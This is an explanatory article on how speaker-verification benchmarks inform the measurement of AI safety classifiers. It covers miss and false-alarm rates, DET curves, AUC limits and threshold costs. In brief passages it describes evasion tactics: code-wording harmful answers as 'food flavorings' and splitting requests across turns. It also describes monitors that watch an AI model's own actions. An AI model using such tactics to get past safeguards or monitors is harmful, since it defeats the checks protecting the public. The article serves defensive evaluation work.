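# What speaker verification benchmarks teach about measuring AI safety classifiers at deployment scale

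## What do speaker verification and AI safety classifiers have in common?

Speaker verification automatically decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Telephone banks can use it to check callers, and much the same technology can search a large archive of recordings for one speaker. An AI safety classifier, or guard, is a model that scores prompts, responses or whole conversations with an AI system for harmful content. The company running the system can then block them, reroute them or have a person review them.

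Speaker verification systems work on sound and AI safety classifiers work mostly on text, but both give each case a score and compare it with a cut-off. Both make two kinds of mistake, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind but increases the other. Speech researchers have been measuring these mistakes in public for longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run open evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, with shared recordings and uniform scoring. A second series, ASVspoof, has tested detectors of fake speech since 2015.

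### One voice, one conversation

Suppose a caller claims to be a certain customer. To check this, the system needs speech the customer recorded earlier, called the enrolment, and the caller's speech. Together they form a trial, a single test case for the system to decide. NIST (2024) set the enrolment recordings at roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech and the test recordings at 5 to 60 seconds in the plan for its latest evaluation.

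A neural network first turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom et al.) describes networks that reduce a recording to 192 numbers, trained on up to 836,000 recordings from 14,903 speakers. A statistical model then compares the embeddings of two recordings, weighing how much voices differ between people against how much one person's voice differs from call to call. It produces a score, and a higher score means more confidence that both recordings are of the same person.

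NIST asks for the score as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more probable the speech is if the customer is speaking than if somebody else is. A score of 5.0 (in natural logarithms) means about 148 times more probable. The system accepts the caller only if the score is above a threshold. NIST uses two thresholds, which follow from how heavily it weights each kind of error and how rare it assumes true matches to be. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the threshold is about 4.6 when one trial in a hundred is a true match and about 5.3 when one in two hundred is. A caller who scores 5.0 is accepted in the first case and rejected in the second.

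A conversation with an AI model can take a similar path. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one. A user asks a question and the model starts to answer. A probe scores the exchange. The probe is a small calculation on numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it adds very little compute. Most exchanges score low and continue. A suspicious one goes to a stronger combination of probe and classifier, which scores the question and answer together. If that score is also too high, the user gets a refusal.

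Scoring the prompt and the answer together matters because attackers had found ways to make the answer look harmless by itself. Some told the model to write "food flavorings" when it meant chemical reagents, which made the answer hard to recognize as harmful without seeing that instruction. Anthropic reports that the two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

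### Misses, false alarms and the prior

Every detector looks for one class of cases, the sought class. In speaker verification, these are the target trials, where the claimed person is speaking. The rest are non-target, or impostor, trials. Gonzalez-Rodriguez's *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* defines a miss as a target trial that scores below the threshold and a false alarm as a non-target trial that scores above it. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so no threshold eliminates both errors.

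The invented counts below are for 100,000 trials.

| | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sought class | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outside the sought class | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The false alarm rate is 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. The prior, also called prevalence, is the share of trials in actual use that belong to the class being sought, which is 1% here.

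Each error rate uses only its own row of the table, so a test can contain a far higher proportion of target trials than real life does and still give usable rates. Przybocki, Martin and Le write in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* that NIST's assumed prior of 0.01 represented possible applications of the technology and did not match the make-up of its test data.

The share of detections that are correct depends on the prior. In the table, 900 of the 1,890 detections are correct, a little under half. If both error rates stay the same but only 10 in 100,000 trials belong to the class the system is looking for, it will detect 9 of them along with about 1,000 others. A safety classifier that looks for rare and serious misuse may well face similar conditions, whereas a bank can expect most callers to be who they say they are.

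### Which error is the security failure

If the table describes voice trials at a bank, the 100 misses are genuine customers whom the system turned away, and the 990 false alarms are impostors whom it let in. If it describes conversations, the 100 misses are harmful conversations that the classifier let through, and the 990 false alarms are harmless ones that it flagged. The security failures are therefore in the bottom row for the bank but in the top row for the classifier, because a speaker verification system is built to detect the genuine speaker, while a safety classifier is built to detect harmful content.

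ASVspoof tests countermeasures, which are detectors meant to catch spoofs (synthetic or manipulated recordings that imitate somebody's voice). *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) treats genuine speech as the sought class, so a miss is genuine speech rejected and a false alarm is a spoof accepted. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a spoof detector.

| | Sought class | Miss | False alarm | Security failure |
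|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | The claimed speaker | Genuine speaker rejected | Impostor accepted | False alarm |
| ASVspoof countermeasure | Genuine speech | Genuine speech rejected | Spoof accepted | False alarm |
| Safety classifier | Harmful content | Harmful content let through | Harmless content flagged | Miss |

The first row holds for access control, but speaker recognition has other uses. When an investigator searches an archive for a wanted person's voice, missing a recording may be the worse error. NIST's early settings suit that search better than they suit a bank. Its *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Evaluation Plan* (1999) weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and assumed that only one trial in a hundred was a target. In this respect, a safety classifier is more like the archive search than like access control, since both look for something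 rare and unwelcome in a lot of ordinary material.

AI companies mostly write "false positive" for a false alarm and "false negative" for a miss. From here on, a safety classifier's miss always means harmful content let through, and its false alarm means harmless content flagged. For ASVspoof, it is safer to describe the errors as genuine speech rejected and spoofs accepted. The distinction matters because a low false alarm rate is evidence that a voice lock is secure. For a safety classifier, it shows only that few harmless users get flagged, and even a classifier that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero.

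### What the speech evaluations test, and how they grew

NIST has always asked systems the same basic question, whether a given person is speaking in a given recording, but its evaluations have grown. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) counts 10 systems and 4,000 trials in 1996. Recent rounds typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of trials, and there have been about 20 evaluations. In 1999, NIST sent out the recordings on CD-ROM, with about 250 target speakers of each sex, and every system had to return a true-or-false decision and a score for each trial. By 2012, NIST asked only for the score, as a log-likelihood ratio, and applied the threshold itself (NIST, *SRE12 Results*). A related telephone-speech challenge in 2019 drew 1,347 submissions from 67 organisations, according to NIST.

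Progress over the years is harder to judge than growth, because NIST kept changing the recordings. Between 2004 and 2005, the best system's equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) fell by about half. A couple of teams checked whether the new test was just easier by running their 2004 systems on the 2005 data. For one of these teams, Przybocki and colleagues report that the new data may have been slightly easier, but that this explained only a small part of the gain. In other years, the best results got worse when NIST moved from landlines to mobile phones, or to a harder collection of calls.

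The most recent round, in 2024, used phone calls and home-made videos from people speaking Tunisian Arabic, French and English, with separate tracks for audio, for images and for the two together. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. Systems that combined audio and images did much better than those that used either alone, and audio systems did much better when their builders could train on any data they liked. Surprisingly, some systems did better with three 10-second enrolment recordings than with three 60-second ones.

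Villalba and colleagues report that one team's audio system had an equal error rate of 5.96% with the prescribed training data and 3.60% with unrestricted data. The 2024 trials included very short recordings, and many compared speech in one language with speech in another, or a phone call with a video. Because of these conditions, an error rate of about 6% after three decades of work doesn't show that the technology has got worse, even if systems in an earlier year had lower rates.

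NIST has not run another speaker recognition evaluation since the 2024 round. The organisers of the Odyssey 2026 speaker recognition workshop (2026) invited further papers on the 2024 data, and *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes that round as the latest in the series.

NIST's speaker recognition evaluations test research systems. On its 2012 results page, NIST warns readers not to treat the evaluation as product testing or use it to infer how well a system would perform in an application. That warning matters to anyone using the series as a model for testing safety classifiers, because people want to know how well those classifiers perform in use.

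ASVspoof grew out of a conference session in 2013. Its first challenge, in 2015, covered text-to-speech (a machine reading text aloud in a chosen voice) and voice conversion (turning one person's speech into another's). The 2019 edition added fakes from deep neural networks, and the 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression. Wang and colleagues note that current tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, and that listeners can no longer tell the best results from real recordings.

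The fifth edition drew 53 teams. Its data come from almost 2,000 speakers using their own equipment, while earlier editions had about 100 speakers in studio conditions. The main evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones, from 16 kinds of attack. For the first time, some of the attacks, seven of the 16, deliberately target the detector, the speaker verification system or both. Many entries performed well overall but worse on those seven. A second track tests complete systems, which must accept the right speaker and reject both ordinary impostors and spoofs.

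### What safety classifiers guard, and what a flag leads to

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the four areas they cover: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its output, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. The classifiers check everything that goes into the model, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a flag with text that somebody else wrote.

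When a request is flagged, a less capable Claude model usually answers in place of Fable, so the user gets an answer and a notice rather than a refusal. If the user has switched this feature off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message and try again. If the weaker model's safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer until they change it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards: a model trained to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, classifiers around the model, and later detection outside the live conversation. It also describes classifiers that monitor the model instead of the user. They check the reasoning and actions of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for unauthorised steps and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before work continues. OpenAI concedes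 that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes human review alongside real-time classifiers for text, images and audio. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI explains that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without fully capturing intent.

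A flag can therefore trigger a second classifier, a switch to a weaker model, a pause, a refusal or human review. A false alarm that gives the user a slightly weaker answer does much less harm than one that halts a long piece of work, although both count once in the false alarm rate.

### Where the two fields differ

Two recordings either come from the same person or they don't, whatever policy NIST adopts, and an organiser who recruited the speakers knows which. Whether a request is harmful, by contrast, is a judgement under a written policy that can change. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it chose to block almost all biology requests. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85% less often in the company's testing. Part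 of that drop reflects a better classifier and part reflects a narrower rule, and the single figure does not separate them.

Harm also comes in degrees. Anthropic sorts biology requests along a range from clearly harmful, through dual-use (open to both good and bad purposes), to very likely benign and clearly benign. Developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, required isolating the toxic parts of snake venom. A chemist or a poisoner could ask for help with similar work, and their requests might be identical. To compute a miss rate, someone has to divide this range into harmful and benign, and reasonable people will disagree about where. Even then, missing a borderline toxicology question counts the same as missing a working recipe for a weapon.

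A trial is harder to define for a safety classifier than for a speaker verification system. NIST gives each system a fixed set of recordings and forbids it to use information from other trials. In a conversation, an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces over several turns. The evidence may also span several conversations, and OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers for users it considers high-risk. A tester can treat a message, an exchange, a conversation or an account as one trial, and the choice changes the result. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless 20-exchange conversations.

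In practice, the errors are not independent. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable after a flag that the safeguards may trigger again while the original request remains in the conversation. One mistaken judgement can therefore produce several false alarms for one user and none for thousands of others. This makes an error rate hard to interpret unless its publisher explains what was counted.

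## Why is one summary number a poor report of a classifier?

A classifier with an adjustable threshold has a different pair of error rates at every threshold. Each pair is an operating point, and a company using the classifier has to pick one. Papers on such classifiers often lead with a single number instead, such as accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve. Two classifiers can have nearly the same number but very different error rates at the threshold used in practice.

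### One classifier, many operating points

Take an invented safety classifier whose scores form two bell curves. Harmless conversations score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Its operator could choose any of these thresholds, among others:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
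| 1.64 | 5% | 9% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 46% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. Machine learning papers call it the true positive rate, or recall.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The invented classifier has an AUC of 0.983 and an equal error rate (EER) of 6.7%, which is the figure in the first row.

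A classifier with a high AUC of 0.983 can still miss more than half of harmful conversations if the operator can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless ones. A reader can't tell whether it does from the AUC and the EER without knowing the shape of the score distributions.

### Why speech researchers adopted the DET curve

NIST began plotting detection error trade-off (DET) curves in its 1996 speaker evaluation. Martin, Doddington and colleagues explained why a year later in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, arguing that no single number can represent a system that trades one kind of error against another. A ROC curve shows the trade-off, but the curves of good systems bunch together in the top left corner of the plot, where they are hard to tell apart.

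The DET curve plots the miss rate in place of the detection rate, so both axes show errors. It also puts both axes on a normal deviate scale, which places each error rate at the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a bell curve lies. On this scale, 0.1% is at −3.09, 1% at −2.33 and 5% at −1.64. The step from 0.1% to 1% therefore takes up slightly more room than the step from 1% to 5%, while on an ordinary axis it takes up less than a quarter as much.

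If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the DET curve is a straight line. For the invented classifier, raising the threshold by 1 moves the false alarm rate down one unit on the scale and the miss rate up one unit. Martin and colleagues found that real systems gave roughly straight lines over much of their range. They also marked points on each curve, including the operating point the builders had chosen and the one with the lowest cost, so readers could see how well the builders had set their threshold.

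The EER is also only one point on the curve. Przybocki and colleagues called it very intuitive, but explained that NIST concentrated on operating points where false alarms are much rarer than misses. Safety classifiers can operate at even lower false alarm rates. Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in live traffic, which is the lowest rate shown on the axes of Martin and colleagues' plots.

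### What the AUC averages over

The AUC is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. False alarm rates between 0.001 and 1 make up 99.9% of that range, so a system that detected nothing below a false alarm rate of 0.001 and everything from there on would have an AUC of 0.999. It would be useless to anyone who needed a false alarm rate below 0.001.

Two detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of harmful conversations at a low false alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores half of all harmful conversations above every harmless one, and scores the rest at random. A second detector scores every harmful conversation at random within the upper half of the harmless range. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, the first catches 50% of harmful conversations and the second catches 0.2%.

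Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, measured how much this matters for real biometric systems, many of which run at false alarm rates near 0.01, 0.001 or lower. They tested seven publicly available matchers for faces, voices, irises and fingerprints without retraining them. The voice test had 310,095 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and a million pairs from different speakers. They redrew the trial pairs at random 200 times and recalculated every measure, a method called the bootstrap, to see how much the results could vary by chance. When comparing two matchers, they used the same redrawn pairs for both.

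In the voice and face results, the true match rate is the share of genuine pairs the system accepts, and the false match rate is the share of impostor pairs it accepts.

| Matcher | AUC | EER | True match rate at a false match rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: ECAPA-TDNN | 1.000 | 0.9% | 0.949 |
| Voice: x-vector | 0.975 | 8.4% | 0.453 |
| Face: ArcFace | 0.979 | 4.4% | 0.922 |
| Face: FaceNet | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.914 |

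The two voice systems differ by 0.024 in AUC (before rounding) and by 0.495 in true match rate. A bank that let in one in every thousand impostors would turn away about 5% of its genuine customers with the first system and 55% with the second.

Of the two face systems, FaceNet has the better AUC and EER, but ArcFace accepts more genuine pairs at the strict threshold. Both differences were larger than chance would explain, according to the bootstrap, but the one at the strict threshold is only 0.8 percentage points. Ahmed and Imtiaz also acknowledge that redrawing pairs can understate the uncertainty, because the same person appears in many pairs, and they name the face result as one to recheck. The voice data came from only 40 speakers, but a gap of nearly 50 points between the voice systems is hard to attribute to the small sample, so it is stronger evidence against relying on AUC.

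### What the biometric standard requires

The current edition of the international standard for reporting biometric performance, ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), deprecates single-number summaries, including the EER, the area under the ROC curve and the half total error rate, which is the average of the two error rates. A tester may still give an overall figure of merit, but it has to reflect the system's actual use, including the cost of each error, and the tester has to explain how they derived it.

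Above all, a report must give both error rates together, over the whole range of thresholds tested. For several operating points, ISO/IEC recommends a DET plot on normal deviate or logarithmic axes. The report must also describe the system, the size of the test, the participants and how the testers recruited them, the thresholds used, and any cases left out of the analysis.

The standard is weaker on uncertainty. It requires testers to estimate uncertainty but makes reporting it optional. Ahmed and Imtiaz mistakenly describe it as calling for an interval on every value.

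Two other provisions of the ISO/IEC standard matter for safety classifiers. The first covers attempts that yield no usable sample, such as a smudged fingerprint. In access control, these count towards the rate at which the system rejects genuine users, so failing to process hard cases can't improve a system's figures. A safety classifier can also fail to return a score, for instance by timing out on a long document, and someone has to decide whether that conversation goes through. The second provision excludes error rates for people deliberately trying to subvert the system, who account for many of the cases that matter most for a safety classifier.

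### Accuracy and F1 for safety classifiers

Recent papers on safety classifiers mostly lead with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the detection rate). *RealGuard* (2026) ranks guards by F1 on three tasks and by the average of the three. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives F1 in its main results and puts false alarm and miss rates in an appendix. *TRACE* (2026) defines both error rates but describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness".

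Two classifiers can have similar accuracy but make different kinds of errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items from seven public benchmarks, with about 200 items per benchmark, roughly half of them harmful. Two of the general-purpose models had similar accuracy, 0.864 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.847 for gpt-4.1-mini. But Qwen flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. On a test that is half harmful, accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two error rates. That average is the half total error rate, which ISO/IEC deprecates.

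The dedicated guards differ even more. The first two columns of figures below are Hu's averages over six of the benchmarks. The other figures are calculated from those averages, assuming that the error rates stay the same when only 1% of items are harmful.

| Guard | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy, half harmful | Accuracy, 1% harmful | F1, half harmful | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
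| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

WildGuard has the highest accuracy and F1 when half the items are harmful. When 1% are harmful, ShieldGemma moves from last to first on accuracy, and Llama Guard 3 comes first on F1. The rankings change only because the mix of items does. With 1% harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than any of the four guards.

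Knowing the mix isn't enough to rank the classifiers either, because F1 doesn't account for what happens after a flag. WildGuard's 13% false alarm rate might be acceptable, and its low miss rate valuable, if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more careful check. If a flag ends the conversation, 13% is unacceptable, and ShieldGemma or Llama Guard 3 looks better despite the misses. Only the ranking of WildGuard above Aegis holds for every use, because WildGuard makes fewer errors of both kinds.

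Some of these differences come from the test itself. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses are harms its developers never meant it to catch. WildGuard and Aegis, by contrast, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names.

Even the two error rates describe each guard at only one threshold. If WildGuard's operator raised its threshold until it flagged only 3.8% of harmless items, WildGuard might miss more harmful items than ShieldGemma does, or fewer. Finding out would require a curve of both error rates across thresholds, and plotting that curve requires a score for each item. Many guards output only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability that the model assigns to that first word as the score.

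### Detection at fixed low false alarm rates

One proposal from the AI alignment community is that anyone presenting a classifier that detects misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) should report its detection rate at false alarm rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and plot the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where a method that reliably exposes a few people is more dangerous than one that guesses slightly better than chance about everyone. If every paper used the same three rates, readers could compare classifiers without reading values off a graph.

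Work on harm detectors suggests that it is worth reporting the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate as well as the AUC. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built simple detectors from the internal activity of 12 language models. Detectors fitted in two different ways had average AUCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but detected 80% and 71% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 0.01. A deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 but detected only 30%. A detector fitted on one version of Google's Gemma 3 and applied to another still had an AUC of 0.922, but it detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a detector fitted on the second version.

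An average detection rate can still hide a weakness against one type of attack. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors against twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Some detectors had a high AUC for a family yet caught few of its prompts at a strict threshold. *Beyond AUROC* therefore recommends reporting a detection rate for each family and the detector's actual false alarm rate on realistic traffic. An attacker needs only one family that works, so the lowest detection rate may matter more than the average.

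The proposal has two limits. A false alarm rate of 0.001 still means a thousand wrongly flagged conversations in every million harmless ones, so a large service may need a lower rate. ROC curves on logarithmic axes also suit weak detectors better than strong ones. Going from 90% to 99% detection barely moves the curve, although it cuts misses by a factor of ten. A DET plot shows the miss rate instead, so on logarithmic axes the same improvement covers a full power of ten. The DET curve is therefore the better choice for a guard that already catches most harmful content.

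### When a summary number is useful

Researchers developing a new method often don't know who will use it, how rare the harm will be or how serious a false alarm will be. AUC lets them compare methods without knowing any of this, and unlike F1 it doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in the test. If one system is better at every threshold, AUC also ranks the two correctly. Ahmed and Imtiaz found this for both their voice and iris systems.

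Summary numbers are also useful when test sets are small. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, AUC is computed from 10,000 pairs, while the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless items. Safety-Flag has about 700 harmless items, so a single false alarm already puts the rate above 0.1%, and the set is too small to measure detection at that rate. But Safety-Flag's F1 ranking of general-purpose models barely changed when Hu cut each benchmark to 100 items. Llorente-Saguer reasonably used AUC on just 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to decide which layer of a model to read.

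These are good reasons to use AUC during development, but AUC can't replace measuring the error rate at the strict threshold, and a stable AUC doesn't mean a test is large enough to measure that rate. Changing how the average is weighted may not help either. Ahmed and Imtiaz also calculated a version of AUC that gives equal weight to each power of ten between 0.001 and 1, and FaceNet still scored better. ArcFace scored better on averages confined to low false match rates, but someone must decide how the system will operate before choosing that range.

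### A model report for a safety classifier

The table below adapts the biometric standard's requirements and Ahmed and Imtiaz's reporting checklist to safety classifiers. The entries describe both the invented classifier with the two bell curves and an invented test of it. The intervals assume independent trials.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sought class | The harm covered and the version of the policy that defines it | Help with making chemical weapons, policy version 3 |
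| Trial | Whether one trial is a message, an exchange, a conversation or an account | One conversation |
| Effect of a flag | What happens to the user | The conversation pauses |
| Threshold | The value in use, and when the developer fixed it | 3.09, fixed before the test |
| Errors at that threshold | Both rates, with intervals | False alarms 0.10% (0.09% to 0.11%), misses 54% (51% to 56%) |
| Detection at fixed false alarm rates | Rates at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 | 46%, 75% and 91% |
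| Curve | A DET plot on normal deviate or logarithmic axes | False alarm rates from 0.01% to 50% |
| Test set | Number and source of trials in each class, and who labelled them | 2,000 harmful, written by specialists; 200,000 harmless, sampled from live traffic and checked by reviewers |
| Breakdown | Misses by type of harm and method of attack, false alarms by type of harmless use | Misses for each jailbreak family, false alarms among chemistry students |
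| Trials without a score | How many, and what the system did with them | 40 timeouts, all let through and counted as unflagged |
| Deliberate evasion | Results against people trying to defeat the classifier, kept separate | Number of attackers, hours spent and successful attacks |
| Summary numbers | AUC and EER, as context only | 0.983 and 6.7% |

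## How should the decision threshold be chosen?

A curve of error rates shows what each threshold would do, but the operator still has to pick one. Speech researchers assign a weight to each kind of error, based on how serious it is, and look for the threshold with the lowest expected weighted error. Companies with safety classifiers often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. These approaches can lead to very different thresholds for the same classifier.

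### Putting a price on errors

NIST's main measure is the detection cost function (DCF), the average cost of a system's errors per trial:

DCF = Cmiss × p × Pmiss + Cfa × (1 − p) × Pfa

Pmiss and Pfa are the miss rate and the false alarm rate, Cmiss and Cfa are the costs of one miss and one false alarm, and p is the prior probability of a target. In 2005, NIST set Cmiss to 10, Cfa to 1 and p to 0.01. With these values, a system that misses 10% of targets and accepts 1% of impostors has an expected cost of 0.0199, with 0.01 from misses and 0.0099 from false alarms.

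That figure is hard to interpret, so NIST divides it by the cost of the best decision that ignores the recordings. Rejecting every trial has a cost of 0.1, and accepting every trial has a cost of 0.99. Przybocki and colleagues therefore divide by 0.1, which gives the example system a normalised cost of 0.199. Users of a system with a normalised cost above 1 would do better to reject every trial.

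Choosing a threshold by counting errors doesn't work when the target class is rare. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer et al., 2021) proves that, with accurate likelihood ratios and the best threshold, the share of wrong decisions can't exceed the smallest of the prior, 1 minus the prior, and the equal error rate. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, even a classifier that flags nothing stays within this limit.

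### The Bayes threshold

If a conversation's score implies a probability q that it is harmful, the expected cost is q × Cmiss for letting it through and (1 − q) × Cfa for flagging it. To minimize the expected cost, the operator should flag the conversation when letting it through would cost more, which is when the odds of harm, q / (1 − q), are greater than Cfa / Cmiss.

By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, p / (1 − p). Rearranging gives a rule that Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, derive in the same way for speaker recognition:

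Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds Cfa × (1 − p) / (Cmiss × p)

NIST's 2005 settings give a threshold of 0.99 / (10 × 0.01), or 9.9. If a safety classifier detects a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and its operator considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.9999 / (1,000 × 0.0001), or about 10.

The two problems have nearly the same threshold because, when the class being detected is rare, the threshold depends almost entirely on the prior multiplied by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The harm is 100 times rarer than NIST's targets, but missing it is 100 times worse, so the two differences cancel out. Brümmer and de Villiers combine these two quantities into an "effective prior", the prior that would give the same threshold if both errors were equally bad. It is 0.092 for NIST's settings and 0.091 for the safety classifier.

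The two systems will still flag cases at very different probabilities. A NIST trial exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 11 chance of being a target, while a conversation exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. Flagging that conversation is still the right decision under the operator's weights, which treat a thousand false alarms as no worse than one miss. An operator who finds this absurd has given misses too much weight relative to false alarms.

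The rule also requires calibrated scores, meaning scores that are true likelihood ratios. If the scores aren't calibrated, the operator can try every threshold on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors.

### How NIST changed its settings

NIST has changed its prices and priors several times, most drastically in 2010.

| Evaluation | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Prior | Likelihood ratio threshold |
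|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2008 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 |

In its plan for that year, NIST (2010) applied the new settings to the core test and one of the eight optional tests, and kept the old settings for the rest. It also scored the two changed tests with the old settings so that people could compare the results with earlier years.

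The normalised cost shows the effect most clearly. Under all of these settings, it equals the miss rate plus the threshold times the false alarm rate. A false alarm rate of 0.1% added about 0.01 to the cost under the old settings. Under the new ones it added about 1, as much as missing every target. Martin and Greenberg (2010) said in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* that the threshold that minimised the cost would typically give a false alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%.

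*The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) describes such low false alarm rates as the region of interest for intelligence applications. An analyst who searches a million calls for one voice gets about 100 false leads at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, but about 10,000 at 1%, which is too many to follow up even if the analyst is more worried about misses.

*Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that many systems had lower false alarm rates in response to the change. But the change was also hard on participants. In the BOSARIS paper, whose subtitle includes "Surviving the New DCF", Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and that NIST underestimated how many trials it needed to measure such rare errors.

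In 2012, NIST partly reversed course by combining the 2010 cost with a second one that assumed a higher prior. It did this partly to make the measure more stable and partly to make accurate likelihood ratios matter over a wider range of scores. It also split false alarms by whether the speaker was known to the system, and weighted each group by its assumed share. NIST (2016) set the costs of a miss and a false alarm to 1 and averaged the results for priors of 0.01 and 0.005, and the 2024 plan uses the same values.

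This history shows the risk of judging a safety classifier with a single, very strict set of weights for misses and false alarms. A developer whose scores are likelihood ratios can report the weighted error for several sets of weights without changing the classifier, because only the decision threshold changes.

### Why the prior shouldn't come from the test set

NIST's 2010 prior, like its earlier one, did not match the test data. The cost function assumed that 0.1% of trials were targets, but in one telephone condition that year the share was 2.3% (708 of 30,373). This mismatch is not a problem, because each error rate is calculated from only one class of trials. For the same reason, a safety classifier's developer can use a test set that is half harmful.

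Taking the prior from such a test set would be a serious mistake. The invented classifier with the two bell curves from the previous section shows why. If the operator considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and assumes that half of all conversations are harmful, the likelihood ratio threshold falls to 0.001. The classifier would then flag 79% of harmless conversations.

Brümmer and colleagues point out that the prior depends entirely on the application, so a speaker verifier can't infer it from the speech it receives or learn it from a typical training set. The same is true of a safety classifier. A company that uses one classifier in a general chatbot and in a tool for professional chemists may need two thresholds, because both the share of harmful requests and the damage done by interrupting a user could differ.

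### Fixed false alarm budgets

Safety classifier developers usually choose a threshold without assigning weights to misses and false alarms. They decide what share of ordinary traffic they are willing to flag, run the classifier on a sample of ordinary conversations, and set the threshold so that it flags that share of the sample.

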